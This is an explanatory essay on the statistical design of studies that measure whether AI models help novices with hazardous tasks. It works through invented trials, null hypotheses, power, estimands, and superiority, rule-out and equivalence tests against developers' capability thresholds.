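# Null hypotheses and thresholds in studies of whether AI helps people carry out hazardous tasks

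## What an uplift study measures and the statistics it uses

An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who can use an AI system with people who cannot. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with the system over what the same person could do without it. Researchers run such studies in education, programming and other ordinary fields. In safety research, participants do tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, most often in biology, so that researchers can learn whether an AI system (usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots) would make an attacker more capable. Developers and governments use the results when they decide how a model may be released and with what safeguards. The experiment yields only counts, such as how many people in each group finished a task, and researchers must make a series of statistical choices to judge the risk from those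 counts.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these experiments. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants. Paskov and colleagues point out that some of these studies find no improvement, although the name "uplift" implies one.

### Why the experiment needs people

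A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, is a much cheaper way to test a model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio estimates in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that building one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study of adequate size costs millions. Anyone with the questions can also rerun them on a new model a month later, which isn't possible with a study of 110 volunteers.

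Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than without it, so a benchmark score for the model alone can't measure it. For example, a model might answer 90% of a set of laboratory questions correctly, but if a patient person with a search engine would reach the same answers, the model's uplift on those questions is close to zero.

People also fail to get the best answers a model can give. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, and found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. A novice may not know what to ask next, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which written questions don't test, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice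 Performance in Biology*. But someone who questions several models for hours, checking one against another, may get further than a test of single answers would suggest.

A benchmark can overstate or understate uplift, and it is hard to know which without running the experiment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial surprised most subject experts and most "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

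### The two-arm design

In its basic form, an uplift study gives the same task to two groups, or arms: an assisted arm, which has an AI system, and a control arm, which works without it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, the volunteers in both arms also had the internet.

Researchers can't recruit actual terrorists, so they begin by recruiting stand-ins, such as students, professionals, or members of the public. Hong and colleagues wanted beginners, so they advertised around Boston and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. They gave everyone the same four-hour course in using AI systems before anyone knew who would be in which arm.

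Then a random procedure assigns each participant to an arm. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated and technically confident might choose the AI system, and a higher success rate in that arm could reflect the people rather than the tool. Random assignment spreads skill, motivation and luck across both arms, even if the researchers never measure or think of them. The arms will still differ somewhat by chance, and the statistics below account for those differences. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician do the random assignment and hid the resulting list from study staff.

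The control arm usually keeps internet access, because a real novice would have it. Uplift is therefore measured relative to what people can do with the internet, and the same AI system would look more useful if the control arm had only textbooks. Internet access also makes it easy for control participants to use a chatbot, whereas control patients in a drug trial can't easily get the drug. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study laptops and network, including the AI summaries that search engines now display. Other teams monitor usage, or let participants admit at the end that they used AI, without penalty.

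Cheating in the control arm shrinks the expected difference between the arms. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without the AI system and 16% with it, and one control participant in five secretly uses it and gets its full benefit. The control arm's expected rate rises to 11.2%, and the gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 4.8.

Finally, assessors score the work, ideally without knowing which arm it came from, because an assessor who expects AI to help may give an assisted participant the benefit of the doubt. Hong and colleagues had their samples coded and mixed across arms before evaluation, and they wrote the analysis code before learning which participants belonged to which arm. Participants can't be blinded because they always know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so some of any measured effect may come from what they expect of AI.

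### An invented trial

Suppose researchers recruit 200 novices, put 100 in each arm, and count how many complete a task.

| | Succeeded | Did not succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Assisted arm | 16 | 84 | 16% |

There are two common ways to express the effect. The risk difference is the assisted arm's success rate minus the control arm's: 16% − 10% = 6 percentage points. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second: 16 / 10 = 1.6. ("Risk" is a habit from medicine, where the event counted is usually a bad one.)

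Another 200 novices would have produced different counts. The standard error estimates how much the difference would bounce around from one such trial to the next:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 100) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 6 points, from about −3 to +15 points. The interval for the risk ratio is calculated on the ratio's logarithm, which has a standard error of √(1/10 − 1/100 + 1/16 − 1/100) ≈ 0.38. Converted back to a ratio, the interval is about 0.76 to 3.35.

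Over the long run, 95% confidence intervals contain the true value in 95% of trials, provided that the assumptions behind them hold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe the interval in a way that is often more useful, as the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. On that reading, the results of the invented trial fit both an AI system that has no effect and one that triples a novice's chance of success.

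A p-value is calculated for one candidate effect size at a time. The test starts from the statistical null hypothesis, which here is the claim that assistance does not raise the success rate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the AI system as the observed one, if the two arms' true rates were equal and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct.

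If the AI system made no difference to anybody, the 26 people who succeeded would have done so in either arm. A new random split of the 200 participants would then put 13 of the 26 in each arm on average, but about 15% of splits would put 16 or more in the assisted arm. That 0.15 is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, the method Hong and colleagues used. The approximate test that matches the interval for the risk ratio gives about 0.11. The two values differ because the approximate test treats whole-number counts as continuous, but 0.11 is close enough for illustration.

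Both figures are one-sided, so only results in favour of the AI system count against the null hypothesis. A two-sided test checks for a change in the success rate in either direction, which roughly doubles the p-value, to about 0.21. A one-sided test makes sense when the worry is that AI helps attackers, because a system that makes attackers less successful doesn't require extra safeguards. Researchers have to commit to it beforehand, since switching to one side after seeing which way the result points would halve the p-value without any new evidence.

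### False alarms, misses and what a p-value is not

Researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is at or below a cut-off they fixed in advance, called the significance level, which is usually 0.05. If the AI system has no effect, researchers using a valid test at that level will wrongly conclude that there is uplift in no more than 5% of trials over the long run. This mistake is called a false alarm, or Type I error. The invented trial had a p-value of 0.11, so its result was not significant. If 19 assisted participants had succeeded instead of 16, the p-value would have been about 0.04, and the result would have been significant.

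A miss, or Type II error, happens when the AI system does help but the test fails to show it. Power is the probability that a study rejects its null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size is real, so the chance of a miss is one minus the power. The invented trial has low power. If the true success rates were 10% without the AI system and 16% with it, a trial with 100 people in each arm would reach significance, one-sided at 0.05, only about 35% of the time, and would miss the uplift about two times in three. Even if the AI system doubled the success rate, from 10% to 20%, the power would be only about 63%.

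This is why "not significant" is such a treacherous phrase. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, set out the American Statistical Association's principles on the subject, and the invented trial breaks several common readings of its own p-value:

- It does not mean that there is an 11% chance that the AI system is useless. The calculation assumes no effect from the start, so it cannot also deliver the probability of that assumption.
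- It does not measure the size of the effect. With 1,000 people in each arm and the same 10% and 16%, the p-value would fall below 0.0001 while the observed uplift stayed at 6 points.
- It is not evidence that uplift is absent. An effect of 6 points fits these data better than an effect of zero does.

Greenland and colleagues warn that a p-value tests every assumption used to calculate it at once. This matters especially in uplift studies, where a large p-value may arise because the AI system doesn't help or because many people in the control group used chatbots on their phones.

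Training does not seem to prevent these misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings in every group. According to the University of Oxford's announcement of a paper on the problem, about 50% of research papers and conference presentations treat a non-significant result as showing no effect.

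Most readers want to know the probability that the AI system helps, and by how much. Bayesian analysis can estimate this, but the analyst must first state how plausible each possible success rate was before the trial, then update those plausibilities with the data. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data, the statistical model and the starting plausibilities. If every success rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally plausible in each arm, the credible interval for the invented trial's risk difference runs from about −3 to +15 points, almost the same numbers as before. The analyst can also say that the probability of some uplift is about 89%, and that the probability of a gain of 10 points or more is about 19%. Different starting plausibilities would give different figures, and with only 26 successes in total the difference can be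 large. Hong and colleagues reported credible intervals alongside their one-sided tests.

The same data from 200 people can thus yield both an 89% probability of uplift and a result of "not significant". Which of the two should guide a decision depends on which mistake would do more harm, and safety work differs from most research on this point. Scientists generally worry first about false positives, because others build on spurious published findings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for p-values below 0.005 before anyone makes a novel causal claim about an AI system's effects, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. This threshold seems sensible for a claim that some product makes office workers faster.

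Under the same rule, though, the invented trial's power drops from about 35% to about 9%, with the test still one-sided and the true rates still 10% and 16%. The trial would now miss the uplift more than nine times in ten. If the task stood in for part of an attack and the developer treated a nonsignificant result as reassurance, the stricter standard of evidence would make it easier to release a dangerous model. Kelly and colleagues themselves list complacency and underinvestment in safety among the consequences of underestimating AI. False alarms also do harm, because they lead to needless restrictions on legitimate biologists. But a second study can correct a false alarm, whereas a miss may come to light only after somebody has used the model to do harm.

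## Turning a safety question into a testable hypothesis

A statistical test needs a hypothesis about numbers, such as equal success rates in the two arms of a trial. Safety policies instead describe people, weapons and degrees of help in ordinary language. Researchers get from one to the other in four steps:

1. A capability threshold, in words: an AI system can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make a biological weapon.
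2. A scientific hypothesis about real actors: if such people had this model, clearly more of those who tried would succeed.
3. An estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate: the difference in success rates on a safe stand-in task, for volunteers of a stated kind, with the model and without it.
4. A statistical hypothesis about that quantity: for example, the difference is zero or less.

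Researchers test only the last of these. At each step they replace something people care about with something measurable, so anyone who applies a test result to the policy has to accept every replacement.

### The wording of current thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two chemical and biological thresholds. The lower one covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic already used that phrase in October 2024 and still has not defined it numerically. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development.

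An Amazon-led team, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compared these texts with those of Google DeepMind and Amazon. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The key phrases differ:

| Developer | Whom the AI system helps | How much | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | people with "basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly" | "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon |
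| OpenAI (High) | "novice" actors | meaningfully, beyond what earlier tools offer | create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind | actors with low to medium resources | uplift relative to a baseline | "development, preparation, execution" of an attack |
| Amazon | a "non-subject matter expert" | materially, beyond public tools | "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon |

OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The following month, it still used the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra* to classify a new model's cybersecurity skills.

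A hypothesis that uses the word "significantly" needs to specify how large an effect counts. Statistical significance alone isn't enough, because even trivial help is statistically significant in a large enough trial. Gupta and colleagues require a difference that is both statistically significant and at least 10% of the range of the scale on which experts rated participants' written plans.

To test whether a model "reliably" helps, a study has to define the word as a success rate. Gupta and colleagues found an explicit reliability criterion for these weapons only in Amazon's policy, and they took the success rate from historical records. In 23 of 89 recorded biological plots, about 26%, the plotters got as far as using the weapon. Plans written with the model therefore met the threshold if experts gave them, on average, at least a 26% chance of getting that far. The same method gave thresholds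 of 55% for chemical plots and 7% for radiological plots, though the radiological figure rests on only three cases out of 42. This method bases the threshold on real events, but "reliably" then means less than one success in ten for radiological weapons and more than half for chemical ones.

A testable hypothesis about novices needs to define who counts as a novice. Hong and colleagues set the limit at two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience. For their biology groups, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in one. Anthropic's policy gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic technical background, so a biology graduate would fit the policy's description but would have been excluded from Gupta's biology groups.

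Gupta and colleagues exclude both people with no training, who they argue can't act on a model's guidance, and experts, who they argue don't need it. They add that including experts would inflate the measured effect. This seems wrong for a randomised comparison, because expertise would raise the scores in both arms. The better reason to exclude experts is that a threshold about novices doesn't apply to them.

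Policies cover experts separately. OpenAI distinguishes people with minimal expertise from highly skilled actors in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, and Anthropic's higher threshold concerns well-resourced teams developing novel weapons. Anthropic does give some numbers for this threshold in footnotes. A team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and the harm would be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. To meet the threshold, a model must let such a team do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists, where "small" could mean hundreds.

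Until May 2026 this higher threshold referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes. Anthropic calls the revision a clarification, but it has a larger effect on trial design because it suggests a different control group. The old wording suggests comparing teams that have the model with teams that don't, whereas under the new wording the control teams would each have a world-leading specialist instead. Recruiting dozens of such specialists for a control arm is impractical.

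### Scientific and statistical nulls

A scientific null hypothesis is a claim about the world that people presume true until evidence overturns it, such as that a model gives attackers no important help. A statistical null hypothesis, like the one tested in the invented trial, concerns only a parameter of one study. Researchers call both "the null", which makes it easy to reject the statistical hypothesis and treat the scientific one as rejected too. But the AI-assisted group can do slightly better on a proxy task even if the model gives real attackers no important help.

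Some null hypotheses aren't worth rejecting. Trott, in *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, imagines dropping anvils on 50 glass cups and feathers on another 50 to test the null hypothesis that the two are equally likely to break a cup. The experiment would reject it, but nobody would learn anything. The hypothesis that a modern language model is no use at all to a beginner with a biology problem is somewhat more plausible, but few people now believe it. Trott recommends looking for a hypothesis that somebody believes and that the data could contradict.

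In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the psychologist Paul Meehl explained why rejecting a null of no difference gives a theory so little support. He argued that effects in psychology are hardly ever exactly zero, because almost everything influences everything else a little, so a study with enough participants will reject the null almost every time. A worthless theory that predicts only which group will do better will still get the direction right about half the time. Larger samples therefore make it easier for a psychological theory to pass, whereas a theory in physics predicts a particular value, so more precise measurements make it harder to pass.

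Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is above the threshold. If it is, a very large trial will almost certainly show the assisted arm ahead. If it isn't, the assisted arm will still come out ahead half the time, on Meehl's reckoning, so this result raises the probability only to about 18%. The real increase is probably smaller, because a model below the threshold probably still helps a little with reading and note-taking. If such models come out ahead nine times in ten, the result raises the probability to just 11%.

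Meehl stressed in later papers that a theory doesn't predict an experimental result on its own. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions, and an uplift study has plenty of them:

- The volunteers resemble the people in the policy in skill, persistence and resources.
- The stand-in task is difficult in the same places as the real one.
- Control participants stayed away from AI.
- Assisted participants used the model about as well as a determined attacker would.
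- The scoring distinguishes work that would succeed from work that only looks good.

If the model is dangerous and all five assumptions hold, the assisted arm should do better. If it doesn't, then, leaving chance aside, at least one of these six statements is false, and we can't tell which from the data. Even if each assumption independently had a 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 59% chance that all five held.

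Safety work also reverses Meehl's problem. A psychologist usually hopes to reject the statistical null and must collect enough data to do so, whereas a developer usually hopes that its model is harmless, a conclusion that resembles the null. A small or careless study is likely to fail to reject that null. The choice of scientific null therefore matters a great deal, and the table gives three candidates. The "margin" is the smallest uplift that matters, fixed in advance.

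| Scientific null | Statistical null | If the data reject it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds nothing to search engines | The assisted arm's success rate is no higher than that of a control arm with the internet | The model gives some help on this task to people like these. The help may be trivial. | The study didn't detect help. It may have been too small to do so. |
| The model is below the threshold | Uplift is no larger than the margin | Important uplift is present on this task, which is a reason for stronger safeguards. | The presumption of safety stands, but the study may have done little to earn it. |
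| The model is above the threshold until shown otherwise | Uplift is at least as large as the margin | Important uplift is absent on this task, which is a reason to accept lighter safeguards. | The presumption of hazard stands. The study hasn't shown that the model is dangerous. |

In the invented trial with 10 successes out of 100 in one group and 16 out of 100 in the other, the confidence interval for the risk difference ran from about −3 to +15 percentage points. If the margin is 10 points, these data reject none of the three nulls, because the interval contains both zero and 10. Given the same data, a developer would therefore keep treating the model as below the threshold if they had presumed safety, and as above it if they had presumed hazard.

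### Writing down the estimand

Drug regulators met a similar problem when companies reported "the effect" of a drug without making clear whether it included patients who had stopped taking it. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards, issued the guideline ICH E9(R1). It defines an estimand by five attributes: the population, the treatments under comparison, the variable measured on each person, the handling of intercurrent events, and the summary that compares the groups. Intercurrent events, such as switching to another drug, happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists.

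An uplift study for a threshold about novices might fill in the attributes like this:

| Attribute | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who have passed at least one college course in a life science, have no degree in one, and have less than two weeks of laboratory experience |
| Treatments | Six weeks with the internet and the new model, its safeguards switched off, against six weeks with the internet and no AI |
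| Variable | Whether the person completes the whole stand-in task within the six weeks, as judged by assessors who don't know the arm |
| Intercurrent events | Anyone who quits counts as not having succeeded. An assisted participant who ignores the model stays in the assisted arm. For a control participant who secretly uses AI, the target is the result that person would have had without it. |
| Summary | Risk difference, in percentage points |

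The safeguards are off because the threshold concerns what the model can do. With them on, the same trial would estimate how much help gets past the safeguards. OpenAI separates these two questions in its framework, first checking whether a model has reached a capability threshold and then judging how likely severe harm would be in deployment, given the safeguards.

The fourth attribute can change the result substantially. Suppose that in the invented trial 10 of the 100 control participants quit, and 25 of the 100 assisted participants did, perhaps because they learned from the model how much work lay ahead. Counting those who quit as failures leaves the success rates at 10% and 16%, a difference of 6 points. Excluding them gives 10 successes out of 90 and 16 out of 75, or 11% and 21%, a difference of about 10 points. But after this exclusion, random assignment no longer makes the two groups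 alike, since the people who stayed may be the more able or stubborn ones.

Counting dropouts as failures seems right for a safety question, because an attacker who gives up has failed. But volunteers also drop out for reasons that wouldn't stop a committed attacker, such as the start of term or poor pay.

Secret AI use in the control arm raises the same kind of choice. In the earlier example, one control participant in five cheated, which shrank the expected gap from 6 points to 4.8. ICH E9(R1) allows researchers to estimate either number. With a treatment policy strategy, they count everyone's result as it happened and estimate the 4.8. With a hypothetical strategy, they estimate the 6 points expected if nobody had cheated, which is closer to what policymakers need to know about AI assistance. But this estimate relies on assumptions about how the cheats would have done without AI, whereas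 the 4.8 can be estimated directly from the observed results.

### What the control arm has

The comparator, meaning the resources available to the control arm, determines whether a study measures the effect of AI in general or of one new release. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 15% with the internet and the models already on the market, and 18% with the internet and a new model. Uplift is 8 percentage points over the internet alone, which is the total contribution of AI, but 3 points over the internet plus existing models, which is what the new release adds. The new model would exceed a 5-point margin in the first comparison but not in the second.

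Developers don't agree on which baseline to use. Gupta and colleagues gave their control groups a traditional search engine. They quote Meta's baseline as "textbooks, internet, existing AI". The April 2025 text of OpenAI's framework compares help for novices with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, but its threshold for known weapons doesn't include this suggestion.

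The incremental comparison is attractive for a decision about a single release because holding back a new model prevents little harm if existing models would help an attacker nearly as much. Some of those models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and keep them, so nobody can withdraw them.

A baseline that includes existing AI models rises with every release. If four successive models each add 3 points, none of them exceeds a 5-point margin, but novices end up 12 points more likely to succeed than they were with the internet alone. Every developer could truthfully report that its own model had made no important difference. A fixed baseline, such as the AI available in 2021 or 2023, would show the total increase, but it gets harder to reproduce each year because search engines now answer with AI summaries and ordinary web pages contain text written by chatbots.

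A trial with three arms (internet only, internet plus existing models, internet plus the new model) can measure the new model's effect compared with both the internet alone and the internet plus existing models, but it needs many more participants. Anthropic's policy also allows for both absolute and comparative assessments of risk. In its risk reports, the company is to acknowledge significant risk in absolute terms even where its own contribution is limited. If a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and the trust that oversees the company must explicitly approve the report.

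### Who has to prove what

In practice, the evidence often fails to reject either null hypothesis, so the conclusion depends on which one was presumed true. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), Anthropic explained when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one. The same month, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

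Policies tend to require proof at two points. Someone must first establish that a model has reached the capability threshold, but the wording usually leaves open who bears that burden and what happens if nobody can tell. Once a model has reached the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which puts the burden of proof for safeguards on the developer.

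People who would presume safety can cite the usual rule that whoever claims an effect must show it. Most software doesn't help anyone build weapons, and an unproven claim of danger can deprive thousands of legitimate biologists of a useful tool. The reply is that this rule suits questions that researchers can leave open for ten years. But a developer has to decide whether to release the model, and under this rule a lack of proof that the model is dangerous permits release.

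A developer can rebut a presumption of hazard, although critics object that nobody can prove a negative. No trial can show that uplift is exactly zero, but a large enough trial can show that it is smaller than a stated margin. A developer can also accept the presumption and respond with safeguards, which usually carry over to the next model. Critics also object that trials take months, so two newer models will have replaced the one tested by the time the results arrive. This is a good objection, but it applies just as much to a trial that sets out to prove danger.

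Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This competitive argument may be a sound reason not to stop work alone, but it gives no reason to believe that a model is harmless. A company can presume in its assessments that a model is hazardous and still decide, openly and for competitive reasons, to go ahead.

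The case for presuming hazard starts from the premise that failing to restrict a hazardous model is worse than restricting a safe one. Let *q* be the probability that a model is above the threshold, *M* the loss from releasing it without safeguards if it is, and *C* the loss from restricting it needlessly if it isn't. Restricting the model has the lower expected loss when *qM* > (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently when *q* > *C*/(*C* + *M*). That cutoff is about 1% if *M* is 100 times *C*, and about 9% if *M* is ten times *C*. In the Bayesian analysis of the invented trial, the probability of a gain of 10 points or more was about 19%, so if a 10-point gain marks the threshold, safeguards have the lower expected loss at either ratio.

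But nobody has measured *M*, and a large enough value would also justify restricting university libraries. Anyone who uses this argument should estimate the harm, not just call it enormous.

Presuming hazard also gives developers a better incentive. A developer that runs a tiny study is likely to get the answer it wants under a presumption of safety, whereas under a presumption of hazard the safeguards stay on and the developer has a reason to pay for a proper study. But a study can be large enough and still be bad. Control participants who secretly use chatbots, bored volunteers and a badly chosen task can all shrink the measured difference, which makes it easier to "show" that important uplift is absent. Anyone who presumes hazard therefore has to check how the trial is conducted as well as how large it is.

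Finally, models keep improving, so a reassuring result for last year's models doesn't show that newer ones are safe. OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, and it prepared safeguards on that basis. Sceptics can answer that forecasts, like other evidence, should be open to revision. Most experts and experienced forecasters, for example, failed to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' trial.

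Presuming that a model is hazardous looks like the better default if it is near the threshold and already has safeguards, since keeping them on while the evidence comes in does comparatively little harm. The case is much weaker where the only safeguard is withholding the model, because *C* is then far larger and the answer depends on an estimate of *M* that nobody has.

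## Choosing what the test has to show

A developer that presumes its model is safe could run the same trial as one that presumes its model is hazardous. They would differ only in the null hypothesis they tried to reject, and therefore in what happens to the model when the evidence is weak.

Let θ be the true uplift, measured on a scale where zero means the AI system makes no difference, such as the risk difference or the logarithm of the risk ratio. Let Δ be the margin, a positive number on the same scale. If the smallest uplift that matters is a doubling of the success rate, then Δ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on the logarithmic scale.

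### Four tests of the same uplift

| Test | Null hypothesis (H₀) | Alternative (H₁) | Mistake that the significance level limits | What a small study tends to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | θ ≤ 0 | θ > 0 | Announcing uplift when there is none | No significant uplift |
| Minimum-effect | θ ≤ Δ | θ > Δ | Announcing important uplift when uplift is no larger than the margin | Important uplift not shown |
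| Rule-out | θ ≥ Δ | θ < Δ | Clearing a model whose uplift is at least the margin | Model not cleared |
| Equivalence | θ ≤ −Δ or θ ≥ Δ | −Δ < θ < Δ | Declaring the arms alike when they differ by at least the margin | Arms not shown to be alike |

The invented trial used a superiority test, and so did Hong and colleagues in their laboratory. Zero is the default null value in most software, but nothing in the mathematics requires it. The textbook chapter *Hypothesis and equivalence tests* uses data from a study in Malawi in which some people received a small payment if they collected the result of an HIV test. The software tests whether the share of under-18s who collected their results was zero, which nobody believed, and rejects this emphatically. The chapter then tests the same share against 50%, simply by changing one number in the formula:

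z = (estimate − null value) / standard error

A minimum-effect test uses this formula with Δ as the null value, and a large positive z counts as evidence of important uplift. A rule-out test uses the same z but requires a large negative value. Medical researchers call a rule-out test a non-inferiority test because companies often use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one.

An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against Δ and one against −Δ, and researchers must reject both nulls before they call the arms equivalent. The test against −Δ matters little for safety, and *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, notes that researchers can drop it, which leaves the rule-out test against Δ.

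Test names vary between fields, so it is safer to read the hypotheses than the label. *Providing Evidence for the Null Hypothesis in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, for example, uses "superiority test" to mean a test against the margin.

The choice of null also determines which error a strict significance level guards against. Kelly and colleagues' level of 0.005 makes it harder to claim uplift in a superiority test, but harder to clear a model in a rule-out test.

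Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm, a control success rate of 10%, and a one-sided significance level of 5%, and the model doubles the success rate. A developer that drops the extra safeguards whenever a superiority test shows no significant effect will drop them about 37% of the time. If it drops them only after ruling out a doubling, it will do so about 5% of the time. The drawback is that when the model adds nothing, the second policy drops the safeguards only about half the time, compared with about 95% under the first.

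*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, because missing a real effect does more harm than a false alarm. It also recommends following a non-significant result with an equivalence test instead of claiming "no significant difference".

High power makes a superiority test much safer. With a 10% control rate, about 290 people per arm would give it 95% power against a doubling, so it would miss a doubling only 5% of the time, the same error rate as the rule-out test. But researchers calculate power from success rates they guess beforehand. If the task turns out harder than expected and only 3% of the control arm succeed, the power against a doubling falls to a little over 50%. A researcher who relies on the original calculation would still read "not significant" as strong reassurance.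 Under a rule-out test, the same low success rate widens the confidence interval and makes the model less likely to pass.

### Reading all four tests from one interval

Researchers don't need to run the four tests separately. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that a confidence interval built from a family of tests contains exactly the values those tests don't reject. A one-sided test at 5% corresponds to one end of a 90% interval, because 5% lies beyond each end, and one at 2.5% corresponds to one end of a 95% interval.

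For the invented trial, with 10 successes in the control arm and 16 in the assisted arm, the 90% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.98. Call its ends *L* and *U*, and write the margin as a ratio *M*. With a twofold margin, the four tests come out as follows:

| Test | Rejects its null if | Invented trial, *M* = 2 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | *L* > 1 | Not rejected | 0.11 |
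| Minimum-effect | *L* > *M* | Not rejected | 0.72 |
| Rule-out | *U* < *M* | Not rejected | 0.28 |
| Equivalence | *L* > 1/*M* and *U* < *M* | Not rejected | 0.28 |

So the trial doesn't show that the AI system helps, but it also can't rule out that the system doubles a novice's chances. It does rule out a fivefold increase, with a p-value of about 0.001.

With a threefold margin, the trial's result depends on the significance level. At a one-sided level of 5%, the trial rules out a threefold increase, because the upper end of the 90% interval is 2.98. At 2.5% it doesn't, because the upper end of the 95% interval is 3.35. Researchers should therefore fix both the margin and the level in advance, or a developer could choose whichever level lets its model pass.

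*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which sets out rules for comparing decision models, follows common conventions in testing non-inferiority at 2.5% and each half of equivalence at 5%. Under those rules and with a threefold margin, the invented trial would show that the two arms are equivalent but not that uplift is below the margin, even though equivalence implies that it is. Using the same level for the non-inferiority test and each half of the equivalence test avoids this inconsistency.

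### Above the margin, below it, or undecided

For a capability threshold, the useful comparison is between the confidence interval and the margin. If the whole interval lies above the margin, the trial has shown important uplift on its task. If the whole interval lies below the margin, the trial has ruled out important uplift on that task. If the interval contains the margin, the result is inconclusive. With a 90% interval, a trial of a model whose true uplift is at or above the margin will wrongly rule out important uplift no more than about 5% of the time. The same limit applies to wrongly finding important uplift when the true uplift is at or below the margin.

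The five invented trials in this table all have a twofold margin:

| Control successes | Assisted successes | Risk ratio (90% interval) | Significant uplift? | Position relative to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 1.60 (0.86 to 2.98) | No | Undecided |
| 100 of 1,000 | 105 of 1,000 | 1.05 (0.84 to 1.31) | No | Below |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 1,150 of 10,000 | 1.15 (1.08 to 1.23) | Yes | Below |
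| 10 of 100 | 19 of 100 | 1.90 (1.04 to 3.46) | Yes | Undecided |
| 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 4.00 (2.35 to 6.82) | Yes | Above |

"Not significant" means that the interval includes a ratio of 1. It puts no limit on the upper end, which is what matters for safety. The trials with 16 and 105 assisted successes are both non-significant, but only the larger one shows that uplift is below the margin. The trial with 1,150 assisted successes shows clear uplift but rules out a doubling, so a developer could truthfully report both that its model helps novices and that the help is below the threshold.

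Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner recommend equivalence tests in *Beyond "non-significant" results* to distinguish a negligible difference from one that the study failed to detect, although a small study will usually still be inconclusive.

Statisticians have proposed similar three-way schemes, but some serve a different purpose. In *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017), for instance, results are positive, negative or inconclusive, and researchers test against zero before they consider the margin. The trial with 1,150 successes would therefore count as positive. That is reasonable for a journal deciding whether an effect exists, but for a capability threshold it would put trivial help in the same category as a fourfold increase.

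Gupta and colleagues' rule requires an observed difference that is statistically significantly different from zero and at least 10% of the scale. It compares this 10% margin with the estimate without accounting for the uncertainty around the estimate, so it is neither a minimum-effect test nor a rule-out test. On a 100-point scale, an observed difference of 12 points with a standard error of 4 would meet both conditions, although the 90% interval runs from about 5 to 19 and so includes values below the margin.

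The rule can also miss uplift that matters. If the true uplift on a measure is exactly 10 points, the observed difference will be below 10 points in about half of all studies, however many people take part.

 

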